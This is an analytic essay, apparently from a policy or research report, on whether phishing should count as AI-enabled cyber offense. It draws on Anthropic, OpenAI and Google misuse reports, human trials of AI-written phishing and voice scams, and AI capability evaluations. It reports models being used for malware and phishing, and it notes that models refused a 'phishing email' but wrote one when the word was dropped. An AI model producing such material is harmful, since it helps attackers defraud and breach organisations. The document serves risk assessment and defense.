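The most common use of Claude was building or refining one's own attack tools, which MITRE calls developing capabilities. This appeared in 574 accounts, or 69 percent, and 560 of those accounts were used to develop malware. About 65 percent of all accounts were used to disguise files or code, and about 55 percent to disable or get around security software.

Guru and colleagues don't give the share of accounts that used Claude for phishing, but Verizon's figures put an upper limit on it. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts. Verizon found that 44 percent of the 837 observations under Initial Access were phishing and 32 percent were exploitation of vulnerabilities. About 370 observations were therefore phishing, so at most about 46 percent of the accounts sought help with it, and fewer if some accounts tried several kinds. Initial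 access as a whole made up only about 6 percent of what Anthropic observed.

Phishing was more common than exploitation among requests to Claude, although exploitation was almost twice as common as phishing in Verizon's breaches. One explanation is that AI helps people attempt phishing more than it helps them succeed. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better in their targets' language without making their messages good enough to fool more people. The two counts also cover different people, since many of the users Anthropic banned may never have broken into anything.

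Guru and colleagues also report an "8.6% decrease" in phishing between the first and second halves of the year. They probably mean percent, because they describe a change in occurrences and write "percentage points" elsewhere. A fall of 8.6 percentage points, say from 45 percent of accounts to about 36, would be a drop of a fifth. But if the figure means percent, and the total was about 370, phishing fell only from roughly 190 observations to 175. A change that small could easily be chance or reflect a different number of accounts in each half, so it is very weak evidence that attackers were losing interest in using AI for phishing.

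### What marked out the riskiest accounts

Lateral movement, or spreading from one system to others after getting in, appeared in only 54 accounts (6.5 percent). Those accounts had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the full sample. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker. Several other techniques were three to five times as common among the riskiest accounts as in the full sample. These included extracting stored passwords from a computer and planting web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker run commands on a web server.

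Opponents of counting attacks on people as cyber offense can cite this as evidence. A request for a phishing email is apparently almost useless for identifying an AI developer's most dangerous users, while a request for help moving through a network is much more informative. A developer with limited time for testing might reasonably start with its model's ability to help users move through networks.

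If this argument were enough to exclude phishing altogether, it would also exclude malware. Guru and colleagues report the same lack of difference for resource development, the tactic that includes writing malware. Dangerous and less dangerous attackers wanted malware at roughly the same rate, yet nobody proposes to remove it from cyber offense. An activity can be common among all kinds of attackers because they all need it.

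These findings also give no reason to rank exploitation above phishing as a way in. The techniques that stood out mostly come after initial access, and the five that Guru and colleagues list as typical of the riskiest accounts do not include exploiting public-facing software. One of the five is the use of valid accounts, and attackers can get the passwords for such accounts by phishing.

Supporters of inclusion can point out that phishing was the largest single category of AI-assisted initial access and that attackers at every level of risk used it. This helps support the narrower version of Premise 3, which requires that AI could make phishing easier. Attackers presumably wouldn't keep asking Claude for help if they got nothing from it. But they might be saving ten minutes on an email they could have written themselves, and a count of requests doesn't show whether they needed the help.

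### How far to trust the score

The link between lateral movement and high scores may be partly a result of the scoring method. Guru and colleagues write that their scoring gives the most weight to lateral movement, password extraction and web shells. An account that used Claude for these would then score higher even if it was otherwise no more dangerous.

They checked for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed. They do not report the check needed for this dispute, which would remove the weight on lateral movement.

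The score may also underrate people who are good at deception. Suppose the caller from the help-desk story had asked Claude to write a short script for the call. Claude grades technical skill by checking the user's requests and tools for things like custom-made software, and it would find none here. The script might look like a scene from a training course, so the caller's intent would be unclear. Anthropic would probably never hear about the call, so it would have little reason to give a high score for impact. The caller could therefore get a low score even if the call let a ransomware gang into the company.

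Guru and colleagues also don't say where the "highest-risk" group begins, so it is unclear how many accounts the comparison of spear phishing involved. According to Verizon, fewer than 1 percent of its 793 accounts, or at most seven, were in the high or critical tiers. If those tiers were the group, one more phisher would have raised its rate by at least 14 percentage points. If the group was larger, most of its members were only medium-risk by Anthropic's standard.

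The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also saw low- and medium-skill attackers using Claude during live intrusions, whereas earlier such attackers had mostly used it to prepare.

### Who is missing from the sample

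Anthropic banned these accounts under the cyber rules in its usage policy. Someone who used Claude only to write deceptive messages might have broken the fraud rules instead, and their account would then probably be missing from the sample. This makes it risky to use the sample to decide what counts as cyber offense, because Anthropic had already made a version of that decision when it chose which accounts to include.

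The sample also leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to map, attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and everyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer. About 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code. A person who only wants a convincing email doesn't need a programming tool, so the sample may lean toward technical attackers. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between people who used the coding tool and people who used only the chat window, but that comparison doesn't show how many phishers are missing from the sample.

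Phishing is also harder to recognize than malware. Code that injects itself into another program to avoid antivirus software has few innocent uses, but a thief and a payroll department might send the same reminder to confirm bank details before payday. Anthropic's automated checks would therefore tend to miss phishing more often than malware, especially when the user asks for nothing else suspicious.

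MITRE's headings could lower the count further. Verizon's 44 percent covers only Initial Access, and the 8.6 percent fall covers only MITRE's main Phishing entry, so both figures may exclude emails with fake login pages, which MITRE's wording places under Reconnaissance. Version 18 also listed Impersonation under Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, found in 84 percent of accounts. Most of that activity was surely technical, but some of it could have been attempts to impersonate people. Guru and colleagues give no separate figure for phone calls.

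All these problems except the small number of high-risk accounts seem likely to make phishing look rarer or less dangerous than it is. So the 44 percent figure supports the claim that attackers often use AI for phishing better than the risk scores support the claim that such phishing is harmless.

### How OpenAI sorts its cases

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes case studies instead of a count, and they are useful here mainly for how OpenAI labels them. Its October 2025 report describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and for writing scripts (OpenAI, 2025). The users wrote in Chinese and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and their activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. OpenAI classed this as a cyber operation. In the same report, it put fraud networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria under a separate heading, and it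 reproduces that section in *Scam operations* (2025).

OpenAI already treats phishing as cyber activity when it is part of an intrusion, and as a scam when the aim is to defraud people. This is close to the most sensible boundary for the cyber offense category, which separates phishing to gain access from phishing to get money. But OpenAI's distinction is only a way of organizing a report, and it doesn't commit the company to testing new models for phishing.

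Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists a fake IT worker scheme as deceptive employment, separately from cyber operations. But someone hired under a false identity may also get a login to the employer's systems, which would be initial access through pretexting.

The same attackers may use both malware and phishing. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware, phishing and stealing passwords. Their activity overlapped with a spear phishing campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI could have caught these users through the malware alone. Checking for malware would help less against the fraud ring in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which ran investment, romance and gambling scams from Cambodia and posed as the police. OpenAI began investigating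 after a tip from WhatsApp. Scams like these fall outside the dispute, but the tip shows that an AI company may need outside help to notice deceptive writing.

### Google's reports and the move to agents

Google also treats deception as an ordinary use of AI in its threat reports. In late 2025, government-backed groups were using AI "especially for reconnaissance and social engineering", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 describes attackers asking models to map who reports to whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of big companies. Google says this lets them write better lures for employees with administrator privileges or access to sensitive data. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs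 of the person using it.

AI could plausibly make phishing more dangerous by speeding up research on targets, even if the emails are no better written. Researching one employee by hand might take an afternoon, and few criminals would do that for each of 500 people. Google describes attackers using AI for this research but doesn't report how many of the resulting emails worked.

The same report describes the first previously unknown software flaw that Google believes attackers found and exploited with AI. The flaw, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web, let an attacker skip the second login check. Google told the vendor and may have prevented a mass attack. The exploit worked only for somebody who already had a valid username and password, which attackers often get by phishing, so the case only partly supports limiting cyber offense to technical exploitation. A safeguard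 against either the theft of the password or the exploit itself could have stopped such an attack.

Google concluded that AI had probably written the exploit because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a made-up severity score. An AI-written email has no such signs, since a real employer would also write clearly and correctly. Public examples of AI-written exploits may therefore accumulate faster than examples of AI-written phishing, even if attackers use AI equally for both.

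Google's later reports concentrate on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, writes that the September report describes a move beyond the earlier use of AI for reconnaissance, coding and social engineering. In November, Google warned that attackers' systems now study software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement (quoted in Mancini, 2026, *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*). Google has a commercial interest in this warning, since it advertises a security product alongside the report in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). Still, the claim fits what Guru and colleagues saw at Anthropic, where the riskiest users had AI carry out attacks instead of just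 helping to prepare them.

The most advanced uses that Google and Anthropic describe in detail are technical, and neither company describes an agent that phones help desks or runs a phishing campaign from start to finish. This is the strongest evidence in the misuse records for those who oppose counting attacks on people as cyber offense.

However, opponents can't easily argue that AI makes exploitation new while leaving phishing as it was. Verizon found that 55 known malicious programs already used the median technique in Anthropic's data, and that under 2.5 percent of the techniques were rare. In October 2025, OpenAI had seen no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive abilities, according to IT Brew (2025). Even in November 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in the company's statement that the autonomous attacks didn't rely on "groundbreaking methods"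 but exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale. The flaw that Google reported in May is an exception, because nobody had known about it. But AI has mostly made familiar technical attacks easier and quicker. If that is enough to make exploitation a distinctive AI hazard, phishing should be judged the same way, by measuring how much time AI saves attackers and how many more people fall for their attacks.

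## Trials of AI-written phishing on people

Researchers have sent AI-written emails to real people and played AI voices to them to test whether AI makes phishing more convincing, cheaper or both. They have good evidence that it makes phishing cheaper, but much less that it is more convincing than a competent human writer, although most trials used models that are now old.

### A tie with human experts

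For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them only afterward that the emails were phishing and that their clicks had been recorded.

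For half the participants, an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web, usually reading two to five pages, and wrote a profile of each person's work, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email, such as an invitation to join a research project related to the person's latest paper. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but usually wrote one when the researchers asked for an "email".

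The other participants got either an adapted spam message or an email that human experts had written. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate | Human time charged per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 30 minutes |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

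With 26 people in a group, a rate of 54 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 73 percent. The AI emails still clearly outperformed the spam. But the spam was barely personalized beyond mentioning a research seminar, so this comparison shows that relevant emails work better than irrelevant ones. The experts' email did as well as the AI emails, so the results don't show that AI is needed to write relevant ones.

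AI matched the experts, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. The trial does show that AI saves labor. When the researchers did the AI's job by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. The automated process cost about four cents per email.

The high click rates may not carry over to ordinary workplaces, because these participants had signed up to receive emails about their interests. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift within a week, so some may never have seen the message. The journal article *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 101 participants, so it is not a second trial.

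### Where the fifty-fold profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large campaigns. They calculated the expected profit from an email as:

payoff × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money − cost of human time − other costs

They took the $136 payoff from an industry estimate. Nobody had a credible figure for how often a phishing click leads to money, so they used the rate at which clicks lead to sales in legitimate online marketing. The median rate was 2.35 percent, and they also tried 0.6 and 7.9 percent.

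Using the median, an email that 54 percent of people click brings in about $1.73, whether an expert or an AI wrote it. An expert's half hour costs $17.28 at the average US wage or $2.74 at the average Russian wage, so the expert loses money at both. The AI email's only advantage is that it takes just one minute of human time, which costs 58 cents at the US wage or 9 cents at the Russian wage. Computing and sending add 5 cents.

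The expert makes a profit in only one of the researchers' six combinations of wages and conversion rates, a profit of $6.10 an hour. Under the same assumptions, AI makes $338.60 an hour, about 55 times as much. The expert loses money in the other five combinations, so a ratio would be meaningless for those.

The profit estimate also counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient, although the experts wrote a single email, about interdisciplinary research jobs, which the researchers sent to everyone in the group. Half an hour spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each, close to the minute counted for AI, so AI had almost no cost advantage for these students, who had similar interests. Heiding and colleagues reasonably say that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. An expert would then have to write many emails, and AI would have a real cost advantage.

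An attacker also has to build the system, which the researchers estimate takes 260 hours, or $16,120. At the Russian wage, an attacker would need to email about 10,200 people to recover the cost at the median conversion rate, and about 54,100 at the lowest. The estimate leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so the estimated profits are probably too high for every method.

The $136 payoff may be the least suitable number for intrusions into companies. If the payoff were about $700, Verizon's typical price for access through an ordinary account, and everything else stayed the same, the human expert would make about $12 an hour after paying the Russian wage. Labor costs therefore limit mass phishing for small sums more than attacks on valuable companies, where the payoff can cover the half hour of human work.

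### A trial on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial at a German university. They started with staff email addresses, searched the web for each one, and found public information for about half (4,010). Small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware used this information to write a profile, choose a plausible sender and compose an email.

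For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote emails to 100 randomly chosen people from the same half, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Other staff got a generic email, either a password notice from a human-written template or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by the researcher | 24 | 24.2% |
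| Generic, written by AI | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 79 | 4.1% |

In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among people with public information about them. About 600 of these people received generic emails instead, in six small groups. Click rates in those groups ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent and averaged about 6 percent. The researchers conclude that personalization almost triples the click rate, but this overstates the gain because most of their generic emails went to people with no public information, who may differ in how they use email.

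More information about a person didn't make the AI's emails more effective. Among the third of targets with the longest profiles, 6.3 percent clicked on the personalized email, barely more than the 5.3 and 5.6 percent who clicked on the generic ones. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from the facts that would have made the email convincing.

The human researcher's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but each click cost almost nine times as much, not counting the work of building the AI system. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher spent about 29 minutes per click, which costs $2.64 even at the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used. AI is therefore the better choice for an attacker unless they need to fool one particular person, such as an administrator.

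Two features of the trial probably lowered the AI's click rate. The university had warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were much weaker than the best commercial ones. In a small side test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's 24.2 percent as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, but the researcher had only seven minutes per email, so that rate is unlikely to be the limit for people or for AI.

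In earlier trials, AI-written phishing emails sometimes matched or beat human ones, but not those an expert wrote to a chosen person. Czybik and colleagues describe three trials. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44 percent, while emails built on an expert method got up to 79 percent. The other two trials were larger and used AI-written emails that were not personalized. Bethany's team, with 9,129 recipients at a university, found that such emails could match human ones. Weinz's team, with 36,699 recipients, saw click rates above 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies, and AI sometimes beat traditional formats.

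### Emails built from Instagram posts

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used a richer source of personal detail, posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. They had five AI models write almost 18,000 emails based on these posts. Ten to 15 posts per person supplied most of the useful information. One email, for example, included birthday wishes based on the target's post about the celebration.

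The researchers considered it unethical to send these emails to the people they described, so they showed screenshots to 70 online participants instead. Some participants saw AI emails and others saw real phishing emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI emails 2.75 for suspiciousness and the real phishing emails 4.44. They found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than genuine business and personal emails, which averaged 3.11 in the same group.

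This is good evidence that AI can write emails that look normal to a stranger, but a target would know more. The emails typically used only one or two true details about the person, and the models invented most of the other names and places. A participant can't tell that "your friend Daniel" doesn't exist. The comparison also favors AI because the real emails came from a database of messages that somebody had recognized and reported, so it would be missing any that fooled everyone.

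Ratings also don't measure what people would do with the email in their own inbox. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written phishing emails, has a similar limitation because its participants knew the emails were phishing and only said whether they would open the link.

### Automated phone calls

A human caller can talk to only one person at a time, so automation could matter even more for voice phishing than for email. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested scam calls on 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, and 16.5 percent said they would or might comply. The most effective call used a cloned voice to imitate a sister in distress, and 36 percent of the participants given that call said they would or might comply.

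Some AI voices did about as well as human ones. But most of the scams were attempts to get money, which is a different kind of deception from a help-desk call. People complied least with the two scams about accounts, in which callers claimed to represent MasterCard or Gmail support. Participants also listened to recordings, so the callers never had to answer questions.

The economic case for AI voice phishing is weaker than for email. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, a human caller loses $27 an hour at US wages, while the best AI systems make between $1 and $3. An attacker would have to run the most profitable system nonstop for 226 days to recover the development cost. If the estimate used the same US wage as the 2024 email study, a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. A caller paid the Russian wage would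 then make a profit of about $2 an hour, roughly the same as the AI, though the AI could also make thousands of calls at once and speak fluent English.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) comes closer to initial access because its AI system asked for passwords in live calls. Researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them made-up confidential information. The system then phoned each of them three times, once with a harmful purpose. In the harmful calls, 124 people (52 percent) gave away the information it was designed to get.

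For 80 of the participants, the caller posed as IT support and asked for a username and password. Judging by the published counts of failed calls, 35 of the 80 handed them over. Of the 20 participants given almost no instructions, 14 gave up the password, compared with six of the 20 who were first warned by a video about earlier attacks on the company. Across all the scenarios, many who didn't comply offered to transfer the call or asked for an email instead, which is close to what a good help-desk rule would require.

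The participants were protecting a fake password for a company that didn't exist, so they had little reason to be careful. The experiment shows that an AI system from 2023 could hold the conversation and sometimes get a password. It doesn't show that the system was better at this than a person, because the researchers had no human callers for comparison.

### How much training helps

The best trial of phishing training suggests that it doesn't make employees much harder to fool, so it may do little to offset what AI adds. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of a large health care organization for eight months. The organization randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none, then sent everyone simulated phishing emails. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2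 percent. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and over 56 percent of employees clicked on at least one phishing link during the study.

The topic of the email mattered far more. Ho and colleagues used ten different emails, and failure rates ranged from 1 or 2 percent for the dullest to over 30 percent for the most effective. This is also a reason to be cautious about the trials of AI. Czybik and colleagues compared AI's personalized emails with only two generic ones, and different topics could have changed the result considerably.

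Other research on training is mixed. Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and reached the conclusion in their title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous simulations with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months, although the study could not fully rule out other explanations. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found that clicking on a simulated email and seeing the training page made employees 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one.

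### From 1,000 emails to a working login

A click can lead directly to initial access if the page exploits a flaw in the browser. In password phishing, though, the attacker gains access only after the victim types in a password and the attacker logs in with it. Heiding and colleagues left these later steps for future research, and Czybik and colleagues measured only clicks.

Hydari and colleagues report on 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked in 12.47 percent of cases, and in the campaigns that recorded password entry, they entered a password in 2.99 percent. At these rates, an attacker who emailed a link to a fake login page to all 1,000 employees of a company would get about 125 clicks and 30 passwords. This is only a rough guide, because the two rates cover different sets of campaigns.

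The company also requires a second login factor. If this is a code, the attacker can collect it through the fake page and enter it on the real site before it expires. If, for illustration, this works for one in five of the stolen passwords, the attacker gets into six accounts. Counting clicks as break-ins would then overstate the number of break-ins about twentyfold.

Now suppose AI personalization multiplies clicks by 1.7, as in the German trial's fairer comparison, and the later rates stay the same. The last column adds phishing-resistant login, such as a security key that works only with the real site's web address, so a fake page at another address collects nothing the attacker can use. The example assumes one stolen password in 100 still lets the attacker in, perhaps because the company left an older login method switched on.

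| | Ordinary email | AI-personalized email | AI-personalized email, phishing-resistant login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 125 | 213 | 213 |
| Passwords entered | 30 | 51 | 51 |
| Accounts entered | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |

The change in login matters much more than the change in the email. In the first two cases, an attacker who needs only one account would gain little from the better email, because with six expected entries, getting at least one is already almost certain. The better email helps more when entry is unlikely. With phishing-resistant login, it raises the chance of getting at least one account from about 26 to 40 percent, assuming employees act independently.

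Real employees don't respond independently, because one may warn the others. In Hydari and colleagues' data, staff reported 5.62 percent of the emails. At that rate, this company's staff would send 56 reports. A security team that acts on an early report could block the fake page before most people open the message.

Attackers can offset some of these defenses by cheaply sending more emails. At 3 cents each, an attacker could send 10,000 emails to ten such companies for about $300 and expect to enter five accounts, even if all ten companies used phishing-resistant login. Writing that many emails by hand, at seven minutes each, would take almost 1,200 hours. This is why Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what any single account can reach, as well as requiring a second login factor.

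Even a perfect security key wouldn't stop the help-desk call, because the caller doesn't have to get past the protection if the clerk replaces it. None of these trials tested AI callers on working help-desk staff.

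## Attack-cost estimates and capability tests

Trials on real people show that AI makes phishing cheaper, but the email is only part of the cost of an intrusion. The attacker may also have to research the target, write malicious code and find the right files once inside. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to identify the most costly of these tasks, so that testers could check whether AI reduces the cost. They organized their estimates by the seven phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain.

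### A basket of attacks

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could greatly reduce the cost of work that only well-funded groups can do now because it takes so much time or skill. Their examples are vulnerability research, exploit development and "sophisticated social engineering", so they treat the difficulty of deceiving people as one of the barriers that AI might remove.

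Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of common attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods. To choose the attacks, they examined records of breaches and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. The attempts include requests for more persuasive fraudulent business emails, for ways to phish Gmail users and for help with attacking routers. Like the requests in Anthropic's records, they show what attackers wanted but not whether it worked.

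The basket contains seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which means overwhelming a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants a harmful script in a web page

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for chains that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These criteria are close to the narrower version of Premise 3, that the cyber offense category should follow the common steps that AI could make easier. Phishing's place in the basket is therefore some expert support for including it in the category, although they made this judgment before they tested any model.

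### What ten specialists estimated

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that account for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost. They recruited ten offensive security specialists from Google and chose 13 major attacks from 2010 onward. These included the Target breach, the WannaCry ransomware attack and SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that hid a backdoor in a software company's updates.

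Each specialist took two attacks and estimated how many days of work a typical Google security expert would need for each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. A second specialist then reviewed or commented on every estimate.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
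| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |

The shares add up to about 100 percent, so each is probably an average over all 13 attacks, including those in which that phase cost little. The two decimal places suggest more precision than one or two people's estimates can give. Excluding SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

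The small expense of delivery understates the importance of phishing, because delivery is only one part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues list three bottlenecks for a phishing attack, which are gathering information about the target (reconnaissance), creating the malicious attachment or link (weaponization), and getting it to the target (delivery). The paper also puts writing convincing emails and fake websites under weaponization, so the 8.30 percent for delivery leaves out much of what AI does for a phisher.

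The three phases account for 63 percent of the average attack. That figure is far too high for phishing alone, because weaponization also includes writing exploits and malware, and reconnaissance includes scanning networks. Some of the attacks, such as WannaCry, spread without anyone opening an email. Phishing's real share could be almost anywhere below 63 percent, and the survey data are not enough to narrow it down.

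The survey also covers attacks very different from the help desk call. That caller had no malicious code to write, trigger, install or control, so four of the seven phases added nothing to the cost. If we remove those four from the averages, delivery's share of the cost rises from 8 to 18 percent, and reconnaissance's from 19 to 43 percent. This is only an illustration, but it suggests deception takes a larger share of the cost in simpler attacks.

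### Adding costs and multiplying chances

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, divided among the phases in the proportions the specialists estimated. If AI halved the cost of delivery, which is 8.30 percent of the total, the attacker would save $4,150. Even eliminating that cost would save only $8,300. Halving the cost of weaponization would save about $18,000, so on this calculation help with malicious code is worth more than four times as much as help with delivery.

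Now consider the chance of success. The attacker must get through every phase, so if the phases are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for each phase:

chance of success = chance at phase 1 × chance at phase 2 × … × chance at phase 7

If delivery works 10 percent of the time, exploitation 50 percent, and the other five phases together 40 percent, the attack succeeds 2 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4). Doubling the success rate of either delivery or exploitation raises this to 4 percent. Doubling the success rate of any one phase doubles it for the whole attack, no matter how little that phase costs.

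Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success lets us compare the two kinds of help:

| What AI changes | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average cost per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | 2% | $5.0 million |
| Delivery costs half as much | $95,850 | 2% | $4.8 million |
| Weaponization costs half as much | $82,030 | 2% | $4.1 million |
| Delivery works twice as often | $100,000 | 4% | $2.5 million |

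The phase with the most room for improvement may be one of the cheapest. Phishing ranks low in the first calculation because sending an email is cheap, and high in the second because most people don't fall for it. If a phase works 10 percent of the time, its success rate can rise tenfold, but a phase that works 90 percent of the time can hardly improve.

The trials on people mostly support the first kind of help, lowering the cost of an attack. If AI removed 90 percent of the cost of both reconnaissance and delivery, the attacker would save about 25 percent of the total, more than from halving the cost of weaponization. Cheaper phishing probably couldn't save more than that in attacks like these unless AI also made the attachment or the fake page cheaper to produce.

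The second calculation can exaggerate the value of a better lure, because an attacker who emails 1,000 employees, as in the earlier example, may already be almost certain to get in. But a caller to a help desk might get only one or two tries before the staff become suspicious, so being more convincing could meaningfully raise the chance of getting in.

The first calculation also changes with the number of targets. An attacker can reuse malicious code, as the one who emailed Lockheed Martin in 2009 did, but has to deceive each company separately. At the average costs in the survey, delivering the code to 14 companies would cost more than building it once.

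Neither calculation covers an attacker who can't complete one of the phases. That attacker has no chance of success, so any percentage increase would understate the value of help with the missing phase.

### Fifty challenges and no one to deceive

Rodriguez and colleagues named phishing as a typical attack but didn't test whether AI could do it. They used 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In these exercises, the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The model had 30 turns, each limited to one command, and succeeded if the flag appeared.

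The challenges covered exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. None of the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list targets a person. Under delivery, where a phishing email might be expected, they list cross-site scripting, man-in-the-middle attacks and two ways of gaining more control over a computer. They recommend that test environments include "simulated user behavior", but a simulated user who opens files is only part of what a test of persuasion would need.

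They also complain that current tests overlook important parts of an attack, mainly evasion, hiding code and keeping access, but they don't mention deception there. Yet phishing has its own row in their chart of where AI might cut costs, which they describe as based on evaluations of current models. That row therefore can't be based on any measurement of how well a model persuades people from these 50 challenges.

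The scores are now mainly of historical interest. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones, and completed 6.25 percent of the vulnerability exploitation tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

### Meta's simulated victims

A year earlier, Meta had shown that a developer could include phishing in its cyber tests without deceiving anyone. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), one AI model played the attacker and another played a victim with an invented occupation, location, cultural background and interests. Over several messages, the attacker tried to build rapport and then get the victim to do something harmful, such as opening a malicious attachment or revealing details of their company's security.

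This meets one requirement for testing phishing as a way in, because the attacker has a particular goal beyond writing a persuasive message. Wan and colleagues ran 250 cases for each model and had another AI model grade the conversations. Four people also graded ten cases per model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model they were grading. The human graders gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Meta's Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53.

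The human and AI grades agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89, which is evidence that the automatic grader could recognize writing that people find persuasive. This agreement doesn't show whether the simulated victims behaved like real ones, and Wan and colleagues warn that they may not.

Meta's results give a reason to take that warning seriously. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the grader judged Llama 3 70B successful in 24 percent of its attempts and the much larger 405B in 14 percent. With 250 attempts each, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But Llama 3 70B also simulated the victim and graded the attempts, so it may have scored higher because it was good at persuading a copy of itself.

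In CyberSecEval 3's other tests, Llama 3 405B gave human hackers no statistically significant improvement over search engines, and it failed to exploit systems effectively on its own. It did produce moderately persuasive phishing in the same suite. In 2024, then, these results were evidence against the claim that AI distinctively changes exploitation and not deception.

### Exploitation in late 2026

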